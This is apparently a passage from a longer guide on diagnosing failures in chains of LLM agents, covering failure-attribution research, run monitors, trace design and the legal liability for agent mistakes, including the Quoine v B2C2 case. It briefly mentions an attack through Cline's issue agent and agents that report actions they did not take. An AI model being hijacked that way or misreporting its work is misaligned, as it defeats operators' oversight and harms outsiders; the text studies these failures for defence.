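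Given the evidence that people review badly, an operator should compare a checkpoint with whatever would replace it, judging both on the errors that would harm outsiders. That evidence doesn't show that a chain is safe without human reviewers. Anthropic's classifier did far better than its testers on planted commands, yet Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

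The studio could also let its customers choose whether a person watches each film before delivery. A shop that orders a new film every week might accept an occasional bad one for faster delivery, while a shop that is opening on Saturday might prefer to wait for the check.

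## Finding the stage that caused a failure

If a customer receives a bad film despite every check, the studio has to find out which stage to repair. The customer sees only the final result, and repairing the wrong stage leaves the fault in place for the next order.

The stage that caused a failure is easiest to find when somebody knows the right answer and can compare each stage's output with it. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, did this with a chain of three agents that answer multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the question with the planner's answer in view, and a critic sees both answers and gives the final one. The test set had 127 programming questions (PythonIO), 283 logic questions (LogiQA) and 263 questions from standardised exams (AGIEval). Barrak assigned models from OpenAI,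 Anthropic and Google to the three roles in eight arrangements.

### A blame rule that needs the right answer

In Barrak's terms, an agent "repairs" an answer if it replaces a wrong one with the right one, and "harms" it if it does the reverse. When the final answer is wrong, a program finds the origin of the error by going through three cases in order:

1. If the executor was right and the critic wrong, the origin is the critic.
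2. If the planner was right and the executor wrong, the origin is the executor.
3. In all other cases, the origin is the planner.

Suppose the right answer is B. The planner answers D, the executor answers B, and the critic answers D. The planner made the first mistake, but the executor corrected it and the critic then made the answer wrong again, so the critic is the origin. Still, the critic could see the planner's D and may have been persuaded by it. The rule can't detect this because it uses only whether each answer was right.

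The third case covers every question that all three agents got wrong. If they answered D, A and C, the planner counts as the origin of the failure under this rule, although the other two made different mistakes. Barrak concludes that most failures the chain could not recover from began with the planner, but the rule accounts for part of that result.

The repair rates need similar caution. As executor, Anthropic's Claude repaired 10.01 per cent of answers, while Google's Gemini repaired only 1.27 per cent. But Claude sometimes worked after GPT-4o, the weakest planner, whereas Gemini worked only after Claude or itself and so had fewer errors to repair.

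Barrak also compared simple handoffs with "accountable" ones, in which the agents pass on their answers in a fixed format and a program records every stage. The results varied widely:

| Planner, executor, critic | Questions | Simple handoffs | Accountable handoffs |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude, Claude, Claude | PythonIO | 61.42% | 97.64% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | AGIEval | 57.41% | 77.19% |
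| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | PythonIO | 99.21% | 99.21% |
| Claude, Claude, Claude | LogiQA | 79.58% | 79.51% |
| Claude, GPT-4o, Claude | AGIEval | 88.97% | 86.69% |

Other figures in the paper suggest that the first row is weaker evidence for accountable handoffs than it looks. As planner in the accountable chains, Claude gave a wrong answer in 15 of 381 attempts at PythonIO questions, or 4 per cent. When it answered the same questions alone, it was wrong 46 per cent of the time. Better handoffs cannot explain that difference, because the planner answers before any handoff. The difference more likely comes from the prompt or from how a program read the answers.

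The accountable chains also cost two to three times as much as a single model. On LogiQA, a chain of three Gemini models answered only two more questions correctly than one Gemini model.

An operator of a live chain can't apply the blame rule directly, because nobody has the right answer while the chain is running. Barrak suggests substitutes for that answer, such as automatic tests or a verifying agent, though a verifying agent may miss the same errors as the agents it checks.

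The paper introduces its Anthropic model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but calls it Claude Sonnet 4 in the prices and results. These are different models, so a reader can't tell which one produced the answers.

### Naming the agent and the step

Without the right answer for every stage, somebody has to read the log and judge. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model can do this. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of several agents. For each run, experts marked the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. If *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, *τ* is the original run, and *τ*⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run that would have followed from correcting step *t*, the decisive step is:

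*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

The experts decided this by reading the logs, without re-running anything. It took three of them about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per run, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first verdicts.

GPT-4o did much worse. When it was given the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases. It found the exact step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but still in only 14.2 per cent of cases. In logs of more than 90 steps, it almost never found the step.

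The verdicts were more useful in aggregate. In the one system with enough failures to count, every method correctly identified the agent that failed most often. An operator could therefore collect verdicts on 50 failures and start with the stage blamed most often, even though many individual verdicts would be wrong.

Reported accuracy is much higher for newer methods. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports finding the right agent 72.3 per cent of the time and the right step 50.0 per cent of the time. *BLADE* (2026) reports 66.8 and 57.6 per cent, averaged over five sets of failures. Much of this apparent progress may come from better models or easier logs, because a model that read the whole log at once found the right step 52.0 per cent of the time in the BLADE tests, compared with about 9 per cent for GPT-4o on Who&When.

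Every stage after a mistake in a chain may look wrong, so finding the cause means separating the step that introduced the error from those that passed it on. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works backwards from the visible failure to find the steps that supplied its information, then forwards through those steps to identify where the error began. On the two parts of the Who&When benchmark, the method found the right step 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points more often than the best earlier methods.

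High scores may also reflect shortcuts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that simple predictors could match or beat GPT-4.1 on existing benchmarks by using surface cues, such as a step's position in the log, without comparing any steps with one another. On one benchmark, models trained on the expert labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points, but they had learned to find where an agent's reasoning stopped. When researchers added more reasoning there, the models' scores fell by up to 99 points. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports accuracy as the gain over guessing from position alone.

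The labels are also uncertain. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three people marked the steps that had contributed to each failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three people, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one. An automatic method can't be much more reliable than the human labels if there is often no single right answer.

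### Raising the alarm during a run

A diagnosis after the run comes too late for a customer who has already received the film. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to monitor a run in progress. After each step, the model receives a record of the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm and names the responsible agent and step. Its training data came from about 2,300 successful and failed runs. The researchers had inserted an error into some of the failed runs, so they knew exactly where it was.

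On held-out runs from the same collection, the model found the exact step in 59.5 per cent of the failed runs and raised a false alarm in 2.4 per cent of the good ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the larger models in the comparison, found the step in 54.0 per cent of the failed runs but raised a false alarm in 43.2 per cent of the good ones, a rate that would make it useless in most chains.

The value of these alarms depends on how often a chain fails. In the film studio, about 115 of 1,000 runs fail:

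- Alarms at the right step: 115 × 0.595 ≈ 68
- False alarms: 885 × 0.024 ≈ 21

If better stages reduced the failures to 10 in 1,000, the same model would raise about six alarms at the right step and 24 false ones. People would have more reason to ignore its alarms.

The studio might also get worse results than these. On a score that penalises both missed errors and misplaced alarms, the model reached 77 to 79 out of 100 on mathematics and programming but only 49 on open-ended tasks such as web research. On Who&When, it found the right step in 57.69 per cent of cases, compared with 38.10 per cent for GPT-4.1. But those percentages correspond to 15 of 26 cases and 16 of 42, so the two models were apparently not scored on the same set of failures.

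*Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) combined checks during a run with repairs that keep the work that is still good. In 9,000 tests, this raised the share of successful tasks from 58.0 to 84.8 per cent and used about 18 per cent more tokens. The checks missed about 21 per cent of failures, and about 12 per cent of the alarms they raised were false.

### Kinds of fault to look for

An investigator who knows the common faults can search a log faster. A widely used list is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they derived it from 150 logs with the help of expert annotators. It has 14 kinds of failure in three categories, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises:

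| Category | Typical faults | Example in the film studio |
| :- | :- | :- |
| System design | An agent disobeys its task or role, or has no rule for when to stop | Agent A changes the camera as well as the logo |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input or fails to ask about an ambiguity | Agent A guesses which logo is "the new logo" |
| Task verification | An agent checks a result badly or not at all | Agent B approves the dark frames |

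The third category is especially important in a chain. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain for estimating probabilities in which later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence.

Finding one of these faults in a log doesn't prove that it caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents and found incorrect verification in 94 per cent of one model's failed runs, but also in 50 per cent of its successful ones. An investigator who looks only at failed runs would overestimate the importance of incorrect verification. Relying on MAST's own frequencies is also unwise, because they changed between revisions, as *Maat* (2026) notes.

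Many faults have little to do with how agents communicate. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 software projects for building or running agents. The most common root causes were data in a format the receiving program did not expect (28.0 per cent) and changes in other software the project relied on (21.9 per cent). Such faults can look like bad judgment by an agent. For example, if an update to the render program renames the field for the output folder, agent B may search an empty folder and report that there is no film. The study also found that weak error handling and limited logging often hid the cause.

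### What a trace must hold

The accuracy of a diagnosis depends heavily on what the operator recorded. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs with complete records, then had a model diagnose them with parts of the record missing:

| Record available to the model | Right agent | Right step |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task and the agents' setup | 57% | 23% |
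| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Without a record of the inputs, an investigator can see that agent B approved a film with the wrong logo, but not whether agent B received the producer's message. If it did, agent B needs a better prompt or model; otherwise, the fault is in the handoff.

For the film studio, the record of one action by agent B could look like this:

| Field | Example |
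| :- | :- |
| Run identifier | The ID of the producer's original message |
| Causing event | The line "complete" from render job 1047 |
| Exact input | The producer's message, the job's log and the 480 frames |
| Model and prompt version | The full version name of the model, and version 14 of the prompt |
| Action and result | Saved the film, and the folder confirmed the upload |
| Permission used | Agent B's credential for writing to the published folder |
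| Person who authorised the chain | The studio's technical director |

Every stage has to pass on the run identifier unchanged, so that one search finds all the records of a run. Each record also has to name the event that caused the action, because the run identifier doesn't show which action led to which. An investigator can follow these events backwards to reconstruct the order, and would notice a loop when the same stages keep reappearing. An action can have several causes. If agent C restarts after an outage and finds three films in the folder, each from a different run, its record has to list all three, or two of the runs will seem to end there.

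The exact input has to include any documents and earlier messages the model received, because a summary may leave out the sentence that caused the error. The operator also needs the model and prompt versions, since a change to either can alter an agent's behaviour on its own. Barrak's paper shows how easily this information gets lost.

A trace needs separate fields for the person who requested an action and the permissions used to carry it out, because an agent may act under the name of someone who did not request it. In Costello's test of ServiceNow's agents, a useful trace would have recorded the administrator who started the task, the person who wrote the ticket, and the permissions that the second agent used.

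The program that runs each agent should write these records, because an agent may report actions it did not take. The records will contain customers' data, so the studio has to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

A good trace also lets the studio test whether a step caused the failure by correcting that step and running the rest again. In Chen and colleagues' tests, such re-runs raised the accuracy of identifying the exact step at fault from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. *CausalFlow* (2026) accepts a step as a cause only if some change to it makes the re-run succeed. This happened for 68 to 84 per cent of the steps it had flagged.

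Re-runs can mislead when an agent's behaviour varies. Suppose agent A deletes the lamp in one attempt out of ten. If the studio rewrites agent C's prompt and runs the order again, the film will be fine nine times out of ten, and the new prompt will seem to have fixed it. The studio should also repeat the run several times with the original prompt and compare the results. It should do this in a copy of the chain that can't send email, so that the customer doesn't receive every attempt.

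### Where the trace breaks

Suppose the studio hires another company to render its films. That company records its own job number but not the ID of the producer's message, so the studio can't search both sets of records at once. The studio also can't see which instructions or software the other company used, so it has only the outputs to work from. In Chen and colleagues' tests, having only outputs reduced accuracy in identifying the exact step that caused the failure from 30 to 17 per cent. Those tests included the outputs of every stage, but an outside company may hand over only its final one.

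Chains whose agents belong to separate companies also fail in new ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST came from systems whose agents shared a coordinator and a workspace. When agents have private information and work for different parties, one agent may, for example, never discover that another could have done the job. MAST has no category for this failure, and the trace may not show it because the two agents never made contact.

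When different companies run the agents in a chain, they can agree in advance to pass on the run identifier, keep their own records for a fixed period and release the relevant ones after a failure. If they don't want to share full inputs, each can store a hash of every file it sends or receives. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes it. If the two companies' hashes match, the file did not change between them. Hashes can settle a dispute about what one company sent the other, but they can't be used to find out why an agent misread the file.

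A shared folder can break the trace even within one company. Agent C sees a film in the folder, but an ordinary file doesn't record which message led to it. If agent B later replaces the file with a corrected version under the same name, evidence of the first version may disappear. The studio can prevent both problems by giving each version its own name and storing a small record beside it with the run identifier, the hash and the name of the stage that wrote the file.

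An attacker who can write to the folder could forge that record too. To detect forged files in its shared cache, Cline's release job would have needed to check a digital signature made with a key the issue agent could not use. The signature might also have left evidence of tampering.

### First cause, cheapest remedy and blame

People who ask which stage caused a failure may want to know which stage came first in the causal story, which could most cheaply have stopped the failure, or who is to blame. The answers can differ even when everyone agrees on the facts:

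| | The studio's black film | Cline's unauthorised release |
| :- | :- | :- |
| What came first | Agent A deleted the lamp | Probably an attack through the issue agent, though this is unconfirmed |
| Cheapest way to stop it | Render one test frame before the other 479 | Try the old npm token after replacing it |
| Who is to blame | Perhaps the person who let agent A edit the lighting without a check | The attacker, and Cline for leaving Khan's report unresolved for 39 days |

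Which agent caused a failure depends on how "cause" is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to catch such errors, approves it. Under the rule used for Who&When, the first agent made the decisive error, because correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the second, because the run could still have succeeded until that agent missed the error. The choice of rule therefore affects whether an operator tries to improve the agent that writes or the one that checks.

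Sometimes no stage contains a mistake that can be found by looking at that stage alone. Sun and colleagues give the example of a family trip with a budget of $3,000. One set of records correctly lists a hotel for $2,880 and another correctly lists transport for $720, but together they cost $600 too much. Cheaper accommodation would fix the plan, and a different route might too. A rule that selects the earliest decisive step would pick whichever choice the agents made first.

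The search for a first cause also usually stops at the beginning of the log. Agent A deleted the lamp, but somebody had earlier given it permission to change the lighting, although it only needed to swap a logo. A method that has to choose an agent and a step from the log cannot identify that decision as the cause. MAST handles such cases better because its first category includes faults in the system's design.

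The most efficient fix may belong in a stage that worked correctly. A single test frame renders in seconds, and checking its brightness would catch the missing lamp before the studio wasted more computing time. This is a better place for a gate than agent B, even though agent B approved the black film. Similarly, *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores diagnoses by giving credit for any correction that makes a re-run succeed, whether or not it addresses the earliest cause.

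But an easy fix for one failure may not be the best fix overall. The test frame catches a missing lamp but not an outdated logo, whereas a better prompt for agent A might prevent both. The studio can choose between them by tracking how often each fault occurs and how much it costs.

Blame also depends on facts outside the run, such as what people knew, what they could have changed and what they had promised. If agent A had never touched the lighting before, the studio could reasonably call the black film an accident. If the agent had deleted lamps twice in the past month and nobody had restricted its permissions, the customer would have good reason to blame the studio, even though the trace of the failed run would look the same. The law applies further tests to decide who has to pay.

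## A court case about trading programs, and the law on who answers

In April 2017, three cryptocurrency trading programs triggered one another overnight, and the owner of one sold its coins for about 250 times their value. No person reviewed the trades before morning. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided whether the trades were binding. None of the programs used a language model, but the judges had to consider whose knowledge matters when nobody knew what the programs were doing, a question that also arises for chains of agents.

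### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

Quoine, a Singapore company, ran an exchange where users swapped one cryptocurrency for another. An exchange needs someone who is always willing to buy and sell. Quoine did about 98 per cent of this work itself through its Quoter Program, which based its offers on prices from other exchanges.

On 13 April, Quoine changed the passwords of several important systems but forgot to make the matching change to the Quoter Program. The program could no longer fetch outside prices, so it stopped offering to trade Bitcoin (BTC) for Ethereum (ETH). Nobody received an error message because those messages were turned off. Over the next six days, other users used up the remaining offers.

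Quoine also lent cryptocurrency to some customers. Its platform constantly used the offers on the exchange to calculate what it would cost them to close their positions. If a customer's assets looked too small to cover the loan, the platform bought back the borrowed currency at the best available price, without contacting the customer first. Around midnight on 19 April, so few offers were left that the calculation went wrong for two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, who had both borrowed ETH. The platform began buying ETH in their names.

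It soon reached offers from a program belonging to B2C2, a trading company. The program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange, in steps that each used the result of the one before. If there were no offers to read, the first step would fail and so would all the others. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, who had designed almost all of the program, had therefore given it a stand-in price of 10 BTC for 1 ETH, compared with a market rate of about 0.04 BTC.

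In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309.2518 ETH and received about 3,092.5 BTC. At the market rate it would have received about 12.4:

309.2518 × 0.04 ≈ 12.4

The platform did not check whether the customers could pay. It spent about 3,000 BTC in Pulsar's name, although Pulsar had only about 13.5.

At 6.15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades the same day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms of use described a filled order as irreversible.

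Like the empty record in Redpanda's fraud example, the stand-in price kept a process running when its input was missing and made the missing input look like an ordinary result. A price limit on the platform's automatic purchases, such as twice the last normal price, would have stopped the chain before it reached B2C2's offers. But in a genuine price rise, the same limit would have left Quoine with loans that its customers might never repay.

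### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because its customers had made a mistake. A mistake by one party does not normally cancel a contract, but Singapore's law has two exceptions. Under the common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about one of its terms and the other party actually knew of the mistake. Under equity, a body of rules judges developed to prevent unfair results, a court can set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

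Both exceptions depend on what B2C2 knew, and nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. If only a person's knowledge at the time of the trade counted, a company that traded through a program could profit from any mistake, however obvious.

The judges therefore looked at what Boonen knew as the programmer. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. It could not develop responses of its own, so what Boonen had written, and why, explained its price. The judges considered what he knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They included the later period because an owner might discover that other traders were making a mistake and leave the program running to profit from it.

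The test was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that anyone who accepted the stand-in price would be acting by mistake, and whether he wrote the program to take advantage of that. He did not have to foresee this particular accident to meet it.

The trial judge had heard Boonen give evidence and believed him. Boonen had started with a much higher stand-in price, then lowered it to 50 BTC and later to 10. He mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought it unlikely that anyone would accept the price and had not considered in detail how that might happen. He also did not know that the Quoter Program had stopped. The trial judge called his choice opportunistic but not sinister.

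### Why the trades stood

Four of the five appeal judges ruled that the trades were valid. Neither exception applied, because Boonen lacked the necessary knowledge. The majority also found that the customers had wrongly believed Quoine's platform would not fail, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. The price was a term, but the programs had arrived at it as designed.

The majority compared this with a buyer who accepts a high price because somebody else has told them something false. The sale stands if the seller didn't know about the falsehood. Here, Quoine's faulty platform was the source of the falsehood, and B2C2 was the innocent seller.

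Quoine also had no contractual right to cancel the trades. A notice on its website warned that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the judges found that the notice was not part of its agreement with users. Quoine asked the judges to imagine what the parties would have agreed if they had met on a trading floor. The majority refused, because the parties had chosen to let programs make their contracts and had not reserved a right to review the results.

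Quoine therefore owed B2C2 the proceeds of the trades. The judgment did not set an amount, and it left open what Quoine's customers might claim from Quoine. An operator that wants the right to reverse a chain's mistakes should agree on it beforehand with the people affected. Quoine had written a suitable term, but in a document that was not part of its contract with B2C2.

The majority's test may benefit programmers who think less about how their programs might trade. If Boonen had listed every situation in which someone might accept his price, he might have concluded that nearly all of them involved a mistake, which would have weakened B2C2's case. The law limits this advantage by treating people who deliberately ignore the obvious as if they knew it. But that rule is harder to apply to a programmer who never considers the possibility of a mistake.

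### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades. When people trade in person, the state of the market usually helps show whether a strange price is a mistake. In his view, the majority ignored this evidence by looking at what Boonen had expected when he wrote the program, about ten months earlier. Under their test, B2C2 could lose only if Boonen had foreseen this exact accident, which was impossible, or had believed that nobody would ever accept his price except by mistake.

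Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. B2C2's reaction showed the answer, because within hours it sent an email blaming a breakdown at Quoine. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not accept every result unconditionally. Nor did he think Quoine's carelessness settled the matter, since the same trades could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

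His approach would have spared Quoine a huge loss, and B2C2 would have lost only a windfall. But it would also make trades less certain, because traders could not rely on a sale until somebody had reviewed it. A price that looks absurd may be genuine in a crisis, which is when Boonen said his stand-in price was meant to apply.

Reversing a chain also becomes harder the longer it runs. Before Quoine cancelled the trades, B2C2's program had already sold almost a third of the bitcoins from them on nine other exchanges. Mance wanted to protect innocent later buyers, but nobody argued here that those sales prevented cancellation. In a longer chain, many more people might have bought or used the results by morning, and his remedy would be of little use.

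### Agents whose actions nobody wrote down

The case was apparently the first in which a court had to apply these rules on mistake to trading programs, and the judgment is limited to programs that follow fixed rules. In its trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the Singapore International Commercial Court noted that the law would have to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

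Suppose the film studio lets an agent buy computing time from other companies' agents. One of those agents misplaces a decimal point and offers a €400 job for €4, and the studio's agent accepts. Nobody wrote a rule telling it to accept €4. One company trained the model, another built the agent, and somebody at the studio told the agent to find the best price. A court that looked for the programmer would find several people, none of whom had considered this offer.

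A court could instead look at what the operator knew. The majority in Singapore already considered what the person running a program knew, so this would be a fairly small step. If the studio had noticed that its agent often accepted obvious errors and left it running to save money, a court could treat this as taking advantage of the errors. If the studio had never checked, the court would have to decide whether the studio should have.

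Mance's test is easier to apply to an agent because the court does not have to find a programmer. Any reasonable buyer would have recognised €4 as an error. A court would still have to decide when a price is too strange to be genuine, and a 30 per cent discount would be much harder to judge than one of 99 per cent.

Unlike B2C2's program, an agent built on a language model might write in its log that the price must be a mistake and then accept it anyway. The Singapore judgment does not settle whether a court should treat that log entry as the studio's knowledge. The entry may not show how the model reached its decision, but if the court ignored it, the studio could keep the profit from a mistake noted in its own records.

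### Contracts that no person reviewed

American lawmakers had settled part of the question long before. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that takes effect only in states that adopt it. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has done so. Section 14, which the West Virginia Legislature enacted as *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program can also form a contract with a person who is free to refuse and has reason to know that their actions will complete the deal.

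A company therefore cannot escape a contract just because no employee looked at it. But section 14 does not make every such contract fair or binding, because ordinary contract law still applies. Section 10 protects a person who makes an error while dealing with a program that gave them no chance to prevent or correct it, if they report the error promptly and keep no benefit from it. It leaves errors between two programs to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake. If the film studio and its supplier were American companies, these sections would therefore not settle their dispute over the €4 job.

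The drafters' comments treat an electronic agent as a tool and generally hold the person who uses it responsible for the results. The drafters also anticipated programs that could learn and act autonomously, and left courts free to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. The Act, though more than 25 years old, may therefore cover language-model agents, but it does not settle whose knowledge counts when an agent makes or detects a mistake.

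### California's rule on autonomous AI

The American rule on automated contracts does not determine who pays when an agent harms an outsider. Under a California law known as AB 316, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The law, Civil Code section 1714.46, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

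This covers every company in a chain, from the developer of the model to the operator of the last stage, but it does not make any of them liable. The injured person still has to prove a claim, and a defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that its agent did not cause it, or that someone else was more at fault.

In a chain, the last argument will often be the most useful. After an incident like the unauthorised release of Cline, AB 316 would prevent the operator from defending itself by claiming that the issue agent had acted on its own, but the operator could still blame the attacker or another company's software.

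### Defective software and several liable companies

European law makes it easier to recover money from a group of companies for some kinds of harm. Under the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It applies to products marketed after that date, while the rules from 1985 still cover older products.

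The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that courts should also consider the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. If customers are meant to connect an agent to other agents, its maker could therefore not expect a court to judge that agent in isolation.

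The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product, and each can owe the injured person the full amount. If a court awards €9,000 against three companies and two are bankrupt, the injured person can collect all €9,000 from the third. That company can try to recover a share from the others, although the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* notes that a contract can rule out this claim against a small software maker. A company that substantially changes a product outside the original maker's control takes over liability for it, except for damage caused by a part it did not change.

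Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the person did not use for work. Financial loss alone does not count, and neither does a breach of privacy. A family might have a claim under the directive if a defective agent deleted their photographs, but they would probably have to rely on another law if the agent published them.

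Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A missing trace could therefore hurt the operator as well as the investigation.

### Duties before anything goes wrong

The EU's AI Act sets out what companies must do in advance. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can understand its limits, notice when it is failing, reject its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

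Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skill, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Giving a reviewer two minutes per decision and no power to stop the chain would be hard to reconcile with these duties. Adding an "approve" button would not be enough either, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers let through.

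Companies were due to meet most of these duties from August 2026. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

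Making furniture films is not a high-risk use, so these duties would not apply to the studio. They would probably apply to the recruiter in David C's example, whose model scores CVs. An operator can also make its use high-risk by changing one trigger. If it connects a general-purpose agent to an inbox of job applications and has it rank the candidates, the operator may take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

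Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026), published by IMDA, the government agency for digital media, recommends limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls and helping users act responsibly. A revision in May added practices and case studies on systems of several agents, agents from other companies and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

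A company can ignore the framework without breaking the law, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A person harmed by a chain of agents could not sue under the framework, but might use it to show a court what a careful operator would have done.

### Too many people to blame, or the wrong one

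In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible for the outcome. The Quoine case had a small version of this problem, because no single choice would have been enough to cause the loss. One oversight disconnected the Quoter Program, a disabled setting hid the fault, and the platform's designers had left out a check on customers' assets. Boonen's stand-in price then turned the failure into an enormous loss.

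One objection is that a court often does not need to find a single culprit. The Singapore judges did not ask which employee had forgotten the password change, because Quoine was responsible for all of them. Several people can also be fully responsible for the same harm, just as two drivers can both be at fault for one crash. This objection holds when a single company runs the whole chain or the law makes several companies jointly liable. It is weaker when each company's contract excludes liability and no other rule applies, and it doesn't help an operator decide which stage to repair.

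The opposite danger is that people with little control over an automated system take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for such people, and Passi and Singh mention it in their study of oversight.

But the nearest person sometimes did have control. A reviewer who had plenty of time, saw something alarming and approved the film anyway is not a victim of the system. The term also concerns blame, which doesn't always fall on whoever bears the legal cost. Employers usually have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work, but the employee may still lose their job. Whether the blame is fair depends on what the person could see and whether they had the time and authority to stop the chain.

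### A family video in the published folder

Suppose the film studio is in the EU and pays an outside company to render its films. The owner of a furniture shop sends the studio a phone video of her dining room so it can copy the light. Her children are in the video. The producer types, "Oak table film again, match the light in the dining-room video."

Agent A finds the video but saves it in the job's output folder, not with the reference material. The render service computes the frames and returns the whole folder. Agent B finds a bright, playable video and saves it in the published folder, which anyone with the link can open. Several shops sell this table, so agent C emails the link to all of them.

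| | What they controlled | What they could foresee | What they may owe |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Chat user (the producer) | The wording of the request | That agent A would open the video, but probably not that the chain would publish it | Probably nothing to the family |
| Operator (the studio) | The folders, permissions, triggers and checks | That private files could reach a folder that feeds an automatic email | Probably most or all of the compensation |
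| Agent developer | The agent's general behaviour, default settings and instructions | That agents sometimes put files in the wrong place | A share, if a defect or a broken promise contributed |
| Render service | Its own machines and the files it returned | Very little, if it only processed what it received | Nothing, unless it broke its own duties or the studio's instructions |

The producer made an ordinary request and did not ask the chain to publish the video. If the studio blamed the wording of the request, it would be using the producer as a crumple zone. Blaming the producer would be more reasonable if the studio had told the producer never to give agent A private videos, and had explained why. Even then, the family would probably claim from the studio, because the producer was doing the studio's work.

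The studio had the most control. It chose to let agent B publish any playable video, when it could have accepted only files made from the job's numbered frames. It could also have kept customers' files in a folder that agent B could not read. The risk was foreseeable because the studio knew it received private material and knew nobody looked at a film before agent C sent the link.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the studio would probably be the "controller", the party that decides why and how personal data is used. It would normally have to report the breach to the authorities within 72 hours of discovering it, and tell the family if the risk to them was high. The family could claim compensation for distress as well as for financial loss. The shop owner might also have a claim under her contract with the studio, but her children have no contract with it.

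The product liability directive would probably not help the family, because a breach of privacy alone is not grounds for a claim under it. If one of the children suffered a medically recognised psychological injury, the family could try to bring a claim against the agent's developer. They would have to show that the agent was defective, and a court might conclude that the fault lay instead in how the studio arranged its folders.

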